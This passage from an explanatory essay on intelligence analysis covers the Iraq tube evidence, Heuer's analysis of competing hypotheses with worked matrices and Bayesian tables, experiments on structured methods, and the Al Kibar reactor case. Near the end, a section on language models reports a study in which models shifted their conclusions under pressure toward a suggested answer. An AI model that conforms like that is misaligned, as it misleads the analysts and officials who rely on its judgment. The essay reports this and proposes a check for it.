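If analysts had rejected the bad evidence, they would probably have gone back to something like the earlier judgments, which were right, or nearly right, about the nuclear program and chemical production, and wrong about chemical stocks. Jervis's argument is therefore strongest on whether Iraq had kept old weapons and weaker on whether it was building new ones, especially on the nuclear program. The commission found that an even-handed assessment would have judged the tubes more likely to be for rockets. The CIA analysts' finding that the nuclear program had been revived depended on those tubes.

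The Energy Department is the best counterexample, since it assessed the aluminum tubes correctly and still concluded that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. But its reluctance to disagree with other agencies before a war may partly explain that conclusion, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the same information.

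## Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

The 2005 commission found that CIA analysts had decided Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges largely because they could be used that way. In 1999 the CIA had published a procedure for catching this kind of error, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst scores each piece of evidence against several explanations at once and favors the one with the least evidence against it. ACH is a structured analytic technique, a written procedure that requires analysts to set out their reasoning. Its supporters hope this reduces bias.

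### Where the method came from

Richards Heuer joined the CIA in 1951 and spent 24 years in its operations branch. A dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States, split the branch for a decade from the mid-1960s, according to the CIA's memorial article *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* (2018). Nosenko's case officer wrote a long paper arguing that the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive the Americans, while a security officer argued that he was genuine. Heuer found the case officer persuasive but later came to agree with the security officer. He came to think that both men had chosen their evidence as lawyers do, and that he needed a way to compare explanations without arguing for one.

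Heuer moved to the CIA's analysis branch in 1975 and retired four years later. In the 1980s he returned to help teach a course on detecting deception, where he lectured on the Nosenko case. Shortly after the first course, one of its students used the new approach to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into believing a fire had destroyed its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. This is weak evidence for the method, because the account comes from a colleague who helped run the course and wrote mostly from memory.

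Heuer (1999) brought the method to a wider public in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he had written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* is about what decision researchers call satisficing, or accepting the first answer that seems good enough. An analyst picks a likely explanation, finds plenty of evidence that fits it, and stops, without noticing that most of the evidence fits other explanations too. Most people can't hold several explanations and all the evidence in their heads at once, so Heuer had analysts write them down.

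Knowing the subject well does not prevent this habit. In the foreword to Heuer's book, Douglas MacEachin, who once ran the CIA's analysis branch, recalls forecasts that nearly all the experts agreed on and that turned out wrong because of one plausible but false premise.

### The eight steps

1. List the possible explanations. A group with different backgrounds should do this before anyone judges which are likely. More than seven may be unmanageable.
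2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include the analysts' own assumptions, and anything they would expect to see but haven't seen.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row and mark whether that item is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, or irrelevant to it.
4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to distinguish between them. Keep a record of what was removed.
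5. Work down each column and try to reject the explanation. The one with the fewest minuses is provisionally the most likely.
6. Find the few items that decide the result, and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misread or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Name in advance the future observations that would change the judgment.

The rule in step 5 exists because an analyst can list many facts that fit almost any reasonable explanation, whereas one fact that clearly contradicts an explanation may be enough to reject it.

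Heuer also separates unproven explanations, which have nothing in their favor, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them. Before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, US agencies had reported no indication that it would test in the near term. Heuer argues that a matrix would have included a column for a hidden plan to test, and that analysts would then have asked whether they could expect to see any preparations. His reasoning is fair, though he made the argument after the test.

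Heuer calls the count of minuses a rough ranking and leaves the decision to the analyst. He advises analysts who disagree with the result to look for the factor missing from the matrix and add it. This can improve a poor matrix, but it also lets analysts keep adding rows until the matrix supports their original view.

### The other evidence of a nuclear revival

In *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), most agencies described the tubes, magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools together as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment effort. They thought the return of weapons scientists and activity at suspect sites supported this conclusion.

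Some centrifuges use magnets to hold the spinning rotor in place. Sources reported that Iraq had tried to buy a magnet production line between 1999 and 2001, and one report placed it at a site called Al-Tahadi. Imagery analysts thought that Iraq had put up buildings there in late 2000 that could house such a line. People at the site had reportedly once worked in the nuclear program, although the magnets were probably for missiles.

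Balancing machines correct uneven weight in fast-spinning parts, including centrifuge rotors, but are also useful for ordinary turbines and pumps. The evidence about scientists was that Iraq had reassigned some to its Atomic Energy Commission and reassembled many of the old program's scientists, engineers and managers.

The State Department's intelligence bureau questioned this evidence at the time. In an annex to the estimate, its analysts wrote that some of the dual-use goods were, by all indications, meant for missiles, and that nobody knew whether the magnet line would suit centrifuges. They found the machine tools "troubling" because the tools could help Iraq build the base for a new program. But Iraq had begun seeking such equipment well before UN inspectors left in December 1998, and most agencies thought the revival had started around the time the inspectors left.

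### A matrix for October 2002

The scores below are a reconstruction, not any agency's own. They use only information that US agencies held by October 2002, including the Energy Department's finding that the tubes matched an Iraqi rocket. Two minuses mark a strong inconsistency. The first column is the hypothesis that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program as well as making rockets, which it was known to do. The second is that it was making rockets and missiles without a nuclear program, and the third is that it was rebuilding its industry with no new weapons work.

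| Evidence | Revived nuclear program | Rockets and missiles only | Industrial rebuilding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum tubes | + | + | − − |
| Magnets and a line to make them | + | + | + |
| Balancing machines and machine tools | + | + | + |
| Nuclear scientists regrouped | + | − | − |
| Building at suspect sites | + | + | + |
| No orders seen for end caps, casings or lower bearings | − | + | + |
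| Number of minuses | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The tubes get a plus in the first column because a country that makes rockets will buy rocket tubes whether or not it also has a nuclear program. So the Energy Department could think the tubes were for rockets and still believe the nuclear program had been revived.

At step 4 the analyst would remove the magnets, the balancing machines and the building work because they fit all three explanations. That leaves the tubes, the scientists and the missing orders. At step 5, the revived-program and rocket explanations tie with one minus each.

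Step 6 would show how much the result depends on the tubes. An analyst who accepted the army center's mistaken view of them would put two minuses in the rocket column, and the minuses would total one for the revived nuclear program, three for rockets and three for industry. That one row would make the nuclear explanation the clear winner.

For step 8, an analyst could have listed an order for end caps, or what inspectors would find at Al-Tahadi. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and in March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that none of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in centrifuge bearings, though Iraq probably had the expertise to make ones that could. The agency also saw no sign of renewed nuclear work in the buildings that others had identified as new.

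Hindsight makes these scores look more obvious than they were. Someone reconstructing the case today knows that the tubes' dimensions mattered and that the missing orders deserved a row. Analysts in 2002 had to pick these facts out of many others, and they might reasonably have added a row for Iraq's history of hiding nuclear work. Even the State Department's bureau, the most doubtful, thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep or acquire the means to build them.

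The postwar findings are left out of the matrix for the same reason. The Iraq Survey Group found nothing to indicate that the magnet lines were for centrifuges, although they would have helped Iraq preserve its skills. It judged from the available information that the balancing and spin-testing machines an arms-industry company ordered in 2002 could not have supported centrifuge work. It also reported that new machine tools for the Atomic Energy Commission's workshop were not subject to nuclear export controls and that Iraq had declared them to the UN as required. The agencies had mostly been right that Iraq was buying and building things, but wrong about the purpose.

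### What a count of minuses leaves out

The matrix has no place for the base rate, because every explanation starts with zero minuses. An analyst who thinks a revived program is almost certain and one who thinks it is very unlikely would fill in the same cells and get the same tie. Heuer lets analysts list their assumptions as evidence, so Iraq's record could have its own row, but it would count for about as much as a report on building work.

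Marks for consistency also don't record how probable each sign is under each explanation, and the method doesn't define how improbable a sign must be to count as inconsistent. One analyst might mark all four signs at the pesticide plant as consistent with both purposes and delete them at step 4, although together, if independent, they made a weapons purpose very likely. Another might mark each sign as inconsistent with an innocent purpose because only 20% of innocent plants have it, and so give that explanation four minuses.

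A later version of the method scores evidence from −2 to +2 but still adds up only the negative scores. An explanation that fits four items very well but clashes strongly with a fifth scores −2. It ranks below an explanation that clashes mildly with one item and has little to do with the rest, which scores −1.

The rule also gives an advantage to explanations that are hard to contradict. Suppose the first column becomes "Iraq is reviving its program and hiding the purchases." The missing orders no longer count against it, so it has no minuses and ranks first. Heuer has good reason to keep deception on the list until something disproves it, but under this rule it ranks first because it is compatible with everything. Under Bayes' rule, analysts who add successful hiding to the explanation must also lower its starting probability, because not every program would hide its purchases successfully.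 If 40% would, the starting probability is multiplied by 0.4, which has the same effect as giving the missing orders a likelihood ratio of 0.4.

How the analyst divides the evidence can also change the result. The row for scientists combines two claims, that Iraq had moved some of them to its Atomic Energy Commission and that it had reassembled the old staff. If these become two rows, the rocket explanation has two minuses and the revived program wins by one. CIA analysts thought the tubes' composition, dimensions, cost and tolerances all exceeded what a rocket needed. If each of these had its own row with one minus, the rocket explanation would go from three minuses to five without any new evidence.

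This happens because the count treats every row as independent. The magnet line and the buildings at Al-Tahadi were probably parts of one project, so an analyst who scored both against an explanation would count that project twice. The eight steps don't require analysts to check whether rows share a source or a cause, although they could add such a check at step 6.

Planted evidence gets the same score as real evidence. If the analysts had put Curveball's reports in a matrix, the factories he invented would have counted as much as an inspector's measurements. Heuer suggests adding a scale for how easily someone could fake each item, and asking at step 6 whether the other government knew about the source. Neither changes the count unless the analyst decides to discount the item.

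### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

Heuer also describes an optional refinement that removes some of these problems. Instead of a plus or minus, the analyst writes in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. These are the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule, and the analyst multiplies them down each column. The numbers below are invented to match the earlier marks, where a minus means a probability under 50%.

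| Evidence | Revived nuclear program | Rockets and missiles only | Industrial rebuilding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum tubes | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Magnets and a line to make them | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Balancing machines and machine tools | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Nuclear scientists regrouped | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Building at suspect sites | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| No orders seen for end caps, casings or lower bearings | 40% | 100% | 100% |
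| All six, if independent | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.04% |

The analyst then multiplies each explanation's total by its starting probability and divides each result by the sum of all three. Suppose industrial rebuilding alone starts at 10%, because Iraq was known to make rockets, and the other two explanations share the remaining 90%.

| Starting probability of a revived program | Probability after all six items | Same, but a rocket program would order such tubes only 5% of the time |
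|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 64% |
| 60% | 74% | 96% |

With the tubes scored correctly, the evidence changes the probability of a revived program only slightly. The matrix showed a tie in both cases. The balancing machines, scientists and building work slightly favor a nuclear program, but the missing orders cancel most of that. The Energy Department's conclusion could therefore be reasonable only if the department already thought a revival fairly likely. The third column shows that believing the army center would have raised a starting probability of 10% to 64%.

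The Bayesian table handles split evidence better. If analysts divide a row in two and estimate how likely the second part is given the first, the product stays the same. They can treat evidence with a shared cause the same way. If the buildings only housed the magnet line and add no further evidence, the 74% falls to 70%.

The probabilities used in Bayes' rule are still guesses, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can adjust them as easily as the pluses and minuses in an ACH matrix. The matrix is quicker to fill in, needs no numbers, and leaves a record in which colleagues can find the exact cell they disagree about. It seems most useful for listing the explanations and finding the decisive evidence, and least reliable for ranking the explanations by their minuses.

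### The commission's advice

The commission did not recommend ACH by name in its findings on Iraq, but it asked for much of what the method is supposed to encourage. In its *Case Study*, it concluded that "disciplined use of alternative hypotheses" could have helped analysts stop forcing new information into an existing theory. It cited the tubes, the trucks at the ammunition depots and the small drones as cases where analysts had not fully considered explanations other than banned weapons.

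Congress had already passed an intelligence reform law in 2004 that required the agencies to set up ways of ensuring that analysts considered alternatives. The commissioners supported special groups for this purpose, and wanted some of them to argue formally against the prevailing view. They wrote that these groups must be "licensed to be troublesome". The groups also had to be free to argue that a threat was either smaller or larger than the agencies thought. The commissioners thought that Team B, a panel of outsiders that reassessed Soviet power in the 1970s, had failed on this point because it only took a harder line.

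The commissioners expected such groups to be an incomplete solution at best, because the groups review a judgment only after analysts have interpreted the evidence. They wanted analysts to test each piece of evidence against alternatives from the beginning, but accepted that nobody could start every assessment from nothing or ignore a country's history.

They also wanted more competition between agencies. The dissenters in the 2002 estimate had been at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority, and the larger problem was that most analysts were "thinking the same thing". If those analysts had filled in a matrix together, they would probably have agreed on the tubes row too and concluded that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

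## What experiments show about structured methods

An official US manual from 2009 described ACH as "a highly effective technique" for handling large amounts of data, but cited no test of it. Researchers have since compared people using the method with people working as they like. Most of the experiments found that ACH made little difference to the quality of judgments, and some found signs of harm. The experiments were mostly small, many participants were not intelligence analysts, and the tasks were artificial.

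### Early tests of bias

Heuer meant ACH to counter confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or trusting evidence that fits an explanation one already favors. Lehner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a case about an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. ACH reduced the bias among non-analysts but had no effect on intelligence analysts. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that the experiment had only 24 participants, an average of six in each of four conditions. Differences between such small groups can easily be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence both that ACH helps non-analysts and that it doesn't help analysts.

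In 2019, Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from US intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Whitesmith looked for confirmation bias and for order effects, in which people give too much weight to whatever they read first or last. ACH had no statistically significant effect on either. The possibility that a source was lying influenced participants' judgments of credibility more than anything else.

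This experiment was also small. Whitesmith calculated that it had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect, 45% for a medium one and 23% for a small one. If ACH had a medium benefit, the experiment would miss it 55% of the time. If ACH had no benefit, the experiment would find none 95% of the time. The null result is thus about 0.58 times as likely if ACH has a medium benefit as if it has none, which would lower a 50% belief in a medium benefit only to 37%.

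### Fifty British analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami published the most detailed study of working analysts in 2018. It tested fifty UK analysts on a training course, who had an average of 14 months' experience. A random half learned ACH and then had to use its eight steps on a test problem. The other half worked on the problem before their ACH training and could use any approach.

The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. They also knew how common 12 characteristics, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these the detainee had. This was enough to apply Bayes' rule. If the characteristics are independent, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

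| Average result | Analysts using ACH | Analysts using any approach | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Error per tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 | 0 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation between ratings of each characteristic's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The ACH group did somewhat worse on the first two measures, but chance could explain differences of this size. The only large difference was that analysts who used ACH were much better at recognizing which characteristics were informative. This did not make their probabilities more accurate, although in the other group, analysts who were better at this tended to be more accurate. The experimenters suggested that ACH draws attention to how well each item separates the explanations, but then gives analysts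 a crude rule for adding the items up.

Both groups did worse than someone who ignored the characteristics would have done. An analyst who gave each tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points on average, and one who repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by 9.5. The twelve characteristics contained useful information, but the analysts' poor arithmetic hurt their accuracy more than that information helped it.

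Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the same analysts' written work in 2019. Most of the ACH group had not followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. They were also less likely than the others to use the tribes' population shares, and their conclusions matched their own earlier judgments less often. Of the analysts without ACH, 80% had drawn up a similar matrix on their own, so the experiment compared ACH with other organized work rather than with pure intuition. Arguably it did not test the method as Heuer designed it, but these analysts had just finished their training, so others would probably depart from the rules too.

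The 2018 and 2019 papers are also dependent evidence, because both describe the same fifty people.

### Recalibrating and averaging

The researchers had more success with two corrections they made after the analysts had finished. Recalibration adjusts one person's probabilities to fit the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of several explanations is true, their probabilities must add up to 100%. Averaging combines several people's answers.

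Suppose that three analysts judge whether the pesticide plant makes nerve agent, only pesticide, or some other undeclared but lawful product, and that a correct calculation would give 30%, 55% and 15%. In the table, recalibration divides each analyst's figures by their sum.

| | Nerve agent | Pesticide only | Other product | Sum | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 60% | 60% | 30% | 150% | 16.7 |
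| Analyst A, recalibrated | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Analyst B, already coherent | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Analyst C | 35% | 70% | 35% | 140% | 13.3 |
| Analyst C, recalibrated | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 6.7 |
| Average of the three coherent answers | 28.3% | 53.3% | 18.3% | 100% | 2.2 |

The average is much better than any single answer because the analysts err in different directions. A's estimate for nerve agent is too high, while B's and C's are too low.

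In the experiment with the fifty analysts, the researchers used a slightly different recalibration, which replaces an analyst's figures with the nearest set that adds up to 100%. It reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. Dividing by the total instead reduced the error to 13 points. Recalibrating and then averaging all fifty answers cut it to 9 points, and averaging just three analysts' answers achieved most of the gain.

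Some of this improvement is mechanical, since recalibration also reduced the error of randomly generated answers from 33 points to 21. Averaging random answers reduces their error too, because it pulls every figure towards 25%. But averaging the analysts' answers improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random answers did not, so the analysts' answers contained some information.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If analysts A, B and C had all relied on Curveball, their average would have kept his error, and it might have looked more reliable because it came from three people.

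US agencies have tried another way of combining judgments, a classified prediction market in which analysts bet on future events. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those of conventional analysis on the same questions. Mandel (2019), who favors such methods, advised being somewhat skeptical of the comparison and of the idea that any advantage came from the wisdom of the crowd.

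### Uncertain and repeated evidence

Real intelligence reports seldom give exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel designed a more realistic test. They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online and gave them six cases in which either a gang member or a street artist had made the graffiti. In each case, a background check described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants each said which type of suspect was responsible. The informants had grades for reliability and credibility on a scale that NATO uses. Before seeing the cases, the participants gave a probability for each term and grade, so the researchers could work out what each person's own figures implied under Bayes' rule.

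In one case, the background check and an informant whose reliability nobody could judge both pointed to a street artist, while a "completely reliable" informant said the suspect was in a gang. On average, participants' own figures implied a 71% chance that the suspect was a gang member. They answered 67% for a gang member and 51% for a street artist, a total of 118%. After recalibration, the figure for a gang member was 58%.

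Across the six cases, participants' own figures implied probabilities an average of 33 points from 50%, but their recalibrated answers were only 13 points away. Using ACH made no difference to this caution. The ACH group was also slightly less consistent when it judged the same case with the two answers swapped. When participants scored evidence that had no value by their own figures, they gave it about a third as much weight as conclusive evidence.

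*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure that breaks Bayes' rule into steps. Neither made people more accurate, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Recalibration and averaging again gave large gains. Averaging the answers people gave before using ACH produced a more accurate result than averaging their answers afterwards, and this advantage grew with group size.

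The experiment also included two pieces of evidence that always occurred together, so the second added nothing. People using ACH tended to score both as if they were independent, and did so even more when the repetition was easier to see. The Bayesian procedure did not solve the problem either. For weapons questions, this error matters more than most of the other errors, because an analyst who makes it would count one informant's claims several times.

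Teaching analysts to count cases may work better than giving them a procedure to follow. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts brief training in sorting cases into groups, as the table of 100,000 pesticide plants does. The share who consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the training to 83% after it. The study had no separate control group, so practice may explain some of the gain. Mandel tested the analysts immediately after the training, so how long the gain lasted is unknown.

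### What the matrix changes

Researchers in Britain have also tested whether the layout of the ACH matrix affects judgment. They gave problems to 161 university students and staff. Each problem had two explanations and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. One group saw ACH's layout, with the explanations across the top, another saw the explanations down the side, and the third read ordinary paragraphs. In one problem, a person would choose explanation A by counting only the supporting evidence, but B after considering the contrary evidence.

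Most people who saw the evidence in ACH's layout chose A, as did most who read it in paragraphs, but most who saw the explanations down the side chose B. The researchers suggested that this last layout makes it easier to take in all the evidence on one explanation, because it can be read along a single row. The participants had no training in ACH, so we can conclude little about the full method from this result. It does suggest that putting evidence into Heuer's matrix does not by itself cure confirmation bias.

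In a second study, the researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against each explanation, 19% used only supporting evidence, and 15% used only contrary evidence, as ACH's counting rule requires. When the researchers then made some of the evidence less credible, almost everyone who had weighed both kinds changed their answer as they should have, compared with 73% of those who had used only supporting evidence and 33% of those who had used only contrary evidence. The last group had only nine people, but the result fits the logical objection that the rule ignores useful information. The study also suggests that analysts are less prone to confirmation bias than the method's supporters assume.

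Tests in law have been no more encouraging. In one, 191 law students chose which further evidence to collect about a suspect. Both the group that learned ACH and the group that only read about bias preferred questions that might clear him, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

A newer experiment tested ACH on people with a reason to favor one side. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to act as expert witnesses in an ambiguous child abuse case. Each read a letter from the defense, the victim's lawyer or the court. Participants working for the defense chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer, and ACH did not significantly reduce the difference. The comparison group already had to consider alternative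 explanations under German court rules, so the experiment tested only what ACH adds to that requirement. The result may still be relevant to intelligence agencies, where analysts can feel pressure to support a policy.

A review of six experiments in seven articles concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. It advised agencies not to make the method compulsory. One of its two writers had helped run several of the experiments, so the review is not fully independent, but results from researchers outside that group support the same conclusion.

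### The case for structured methods

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) noted that agencies had long recognized the drawbacks of relying on expert intuition, which gave them a reason to adopt these techniques. Supporters can also claim benefits that accuracy scores don't measure. A reviewer can see from a completed matrix which judgments the conclusion depended on. If the CIA had filled one in for Iraq, the army center's claim that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets would have had its own cell, and a reviewer could have asked which rockets the center had compared them with. Heuer also saw the matrix as a tool for teams of analysts with different specialties, but in most of the experiments people worked alone.

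The experiments also leave out much of an analyst's work. Participants usually received the possible explanations and the evidence, often in a neat list. In Heuer's method, analysts begin by thinking of explanations and looking for evidence, and these were the steps that went wrong before the Iraq war. If the experimenter supplies an explanation that analysts might have missed, the study cannot show whether ACH would have led them to it.

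The critics reply that if ACH fails when analysts are given everything they need, there is no reason to expect it to do better when the evidence is unclear. This is a good argument about combining evidence, which the experiments tested, but a weaker one about finding alternative explanations. Karvetski and Mandel also warn that following ACH's many steps can distract analysts from the subject itself, perhaps the best analysts most of all. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* calls the belief that an imperfect technique is better than nothing "probably wrong" and recommends rigorous experiments outside the agencies, followed by serious trials within them.

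Some laboratory results should carry over to weapons questions better than others. People who struggle to combine exact percentages about a detainee will probably not combine vague reports about a chemical plant any better. The tendency to count the same evidence twice should also carry over, because analysts did so in 2002.

Laboratory findings on how far people under- or overreact to evidence may not carry over to real cases. Karvetski and Mandel's participants were too cautious, while the analysts of Iraq's weapons were too sure. The laboratory participants had no long history with the suspect, no war approaching and no colleagues who had already made up their minds. In the test with the fifty British analysts, the experimenters also supplied the percentages behind every likelihood ratio, and disagreements in real cases are usually about those percentages. If two agencies disagree over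 whether a rocket program would order certain tubes, they need to look up which tubes the rocket uses, because recalibrating their answers won't tell them which is right.

### Words or numbers

Recalibration and averaging need numbers, but most agencies report probabilities in words. PHIA argues that percentages look more precise than the evidence behind them, and this argument applies more strongly to weapons questions than to most others. An estimate built from four signs of uncertain quality can range from below 40% to above 90%. If the analyst reports only a middle value of 80%, officials may take it for a measurement. Numbers also don't prevent overconfidence. In Karvetski and Mandel's experiment, almost a third of participants gave at least one of the five terms or grades a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which no later evidence could change.

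A deeper objection is that probability may not apply to unique events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) traces this doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. Other scholars reply that every event is unique in some way, so its probability depends on the group it is compared with. A base rate for weapons programs has the same difficulty. Analysts who use words instead of numbers face it too, because calling a weapons purpose "likely" is also a guess about probability, though a less precise one.

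The best argument for stating probabilities as numbers is that vague words lose information that analysts have. Mellers and colleagues, who include Friedman and Zeckhauser, two prominent critics of the false-precision argument, present finer response scales as one way to make forecasts more accurate. If fine distinctions were only noise, rounding them off would not make forecasts less accurate. This is easier to check for forecasts, whose outcomes are soon known, than for judgments of a weapons program's purpose, which may stay unresolved for decades.

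Probabilities expressed in words are also harder to combine than numbers, which readers can multiply. If a conclusion depends on three steps and analysts call each one "likely" given the step before, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 17% to 51% on the US scale.

People don't always interpret probability words as the agencies intend, either. Karvetski and Mandel's participants took "highly likely" to mean 77% on average, just below the British range of about 80% to 90%. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues concluded that the current reliance on verbal probabilities is ineffective and recommended that agencies explore using numbers wherever feasible.

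A range such as "60% to 85%", with a sentence on what could change it, answers much of the objection about false precision. Agencies still need a central figure if they want to average or score their analysts' judgments. Analysts could keep exact figures in their working papers and report a range to readers, so that researchers could test the exact figures and the published estimate wouldn't look like a measurement.

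### Language models

Researchers are now testing structured methods on large language models, AI systems that analysts could use to sort documents and suggest explanations. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases built from documents such as accident reports, company filings and scientific papers, with the conclusions removed. Each model proposed explanations worth investigating, once without help and once with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings.

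The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a scale where about 365 points separated the best model from the worst. These changes were almost unrelated to how well the model did without the techniques. In some cases the techniques seemed to hurt models by narrowing their list of explanations, the opposite of what ACH is for. The test measured how useful the proposed explanations looked, not whether the models reached the right verdict, and none of the six subject areas was intelligence.

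Other developers have built tools for weighing rival judgments. *GroundWork* (2026) describes one in which an analyst writes two competing five-year forecasts, then checks both against a collection of documents. Its designers assessed it through worked scenarios and expert comments, so nobody yet knows whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

Language models may also share the weakness that the 2005 commission found in analysts who worked from a presumption. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compared the conclusions that 14 leading models drew from data under neutral conditions and under pressure towards a particular answer. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed. An agency that picks a model for its test scores could therefore get one that adopts the analyst's suspicion. The agency could check for this by giving the model the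 same file once with a neutral question and once with each answer suggested, then comparing the results.

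## Syria's Al Kibar reactor: signs that did converge

In 2007 CIA analysts used a method much like ACH to correctly identify a building in the Syrian desert as a nuclear reactor. The building stood near Al Kibar, in a canyon by the Euphrates, until Israeli jets destroyed it on September 6 of that year. The US government said almost nothing about it in public until April 24, 2008, when senior officials explained to reporters how they had reached their conclusion and how well the evidence supported each part of it. They would not discuss their sources, but the transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), gives a fairly full account of their reasoning.

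### From contacts to a building

The earliest signs were contacts between senior Syrian officials and North Koreans connected with their country's nuclear program. US agencies obtained information on these contacts in 2001, which helped them make sense of older reports, and they estimated that the cooperation had begun as early as 1997. By 2003 they judged from who was taking part that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were doing or where.

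The contacts had other possible explanations. North Korea had long helped Syria with missiles, so North Korean visitors were not unusual, and nuclear specialists might have come to advise on Syria's existing small uranium-extraction and laboratory projects. Crail notes in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress from 2001 to 2006 did not name North Korea as a possible nuclear supplier. A 2004 report instead raised the possibility of help from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official. The CIA may have kept its suspicions of North Korea classified.

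In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images and found a large building near the river that they could not identify. The only good older images were taken after the exterior was finished. Reactors usually have a heavy electrical supply, large ventilation ducts and, above all, a cooling system, but analysts could see none of these.

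Suppose, to use invented numbers, that analysts thought there was a 40% chance that the region contained a hidden reactor, and they found five buildings they could not explain. If the reactor had to be one of the five and nothing favored any of them, each had an 8% chance of being it. That is low, but much higher than the chance for an unexplained desert building that nobody had linked to nuclear specialists, which might be one in 10,000.

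### What the photographs changed

In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of ground-level photographs of the building, taken inside and outside at several stages of construction. They showed a steel liner for a concrete reactor vessel and the tops of vertical tubes for control rods and fuel. The tubes were arranged much like those at Yongbyon, the North Korean reactor that made the plutonium for that country's weapons. Both reactors were gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, using carbon dioxide to carry away heat and graphite to slow neutrons. Reactors of this type can run on natural uranium, so they do not require an enrichment plant. The photographs also showed the building before Syria added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid an outline similar to Yongbyon's.

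A water-treatment plant does not contain a reactor vessel, so the remaining doubt was whether the photographs were genuine and showed this building. Analysts compared them with the satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. They could also trace one ventilation duct from a crawlspace inside, through a window, to the place where satellites had photographed it from above.

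Syria then unintentionally provided a further check on October 10, 2007, when it blew up what the Israeli bombs had left standing. The explosion exposed the heavily reinforced concrete inside, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for heat exchangers. These were where a computer model based on the photographs had placed them. A forger who knew only the outside of the building would have had to guess this layout.

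Suppose the photographs had a likelihood ratio of 1,000, with the small chance of forgery or a mix-up keeping it from being higher.

| Analyst's starting point | Probability of a reactor before the photographs | After the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of the contacts and the 2005 report | 8% | 99% |
| Knows only that the building is unexplained | 0.01% | 9% |

In this example the earlier signs multiplied the odds by about 870, almost as much as the photographs did. Analysts also used them to work out which building to compare the photographs with. But the earlier signs could not have settled the question, since they left the building far more likely to be something other than a reactor. If the exposed concrete multiplies the odds by another 100, even the analyst who started at 0.01% reaches 91%.

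People who had not seen the photographs mostly remained unsure. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security published satellite pictures in October 2007 and cautiously supported the reactor explanation, according to *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a site profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, was skeptical. His agency examined satellite images that month, and Crail reports that the results were inconclusive. When news of the interior photographs came out the following April, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis responded in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) with "Well, finally, some evidence".

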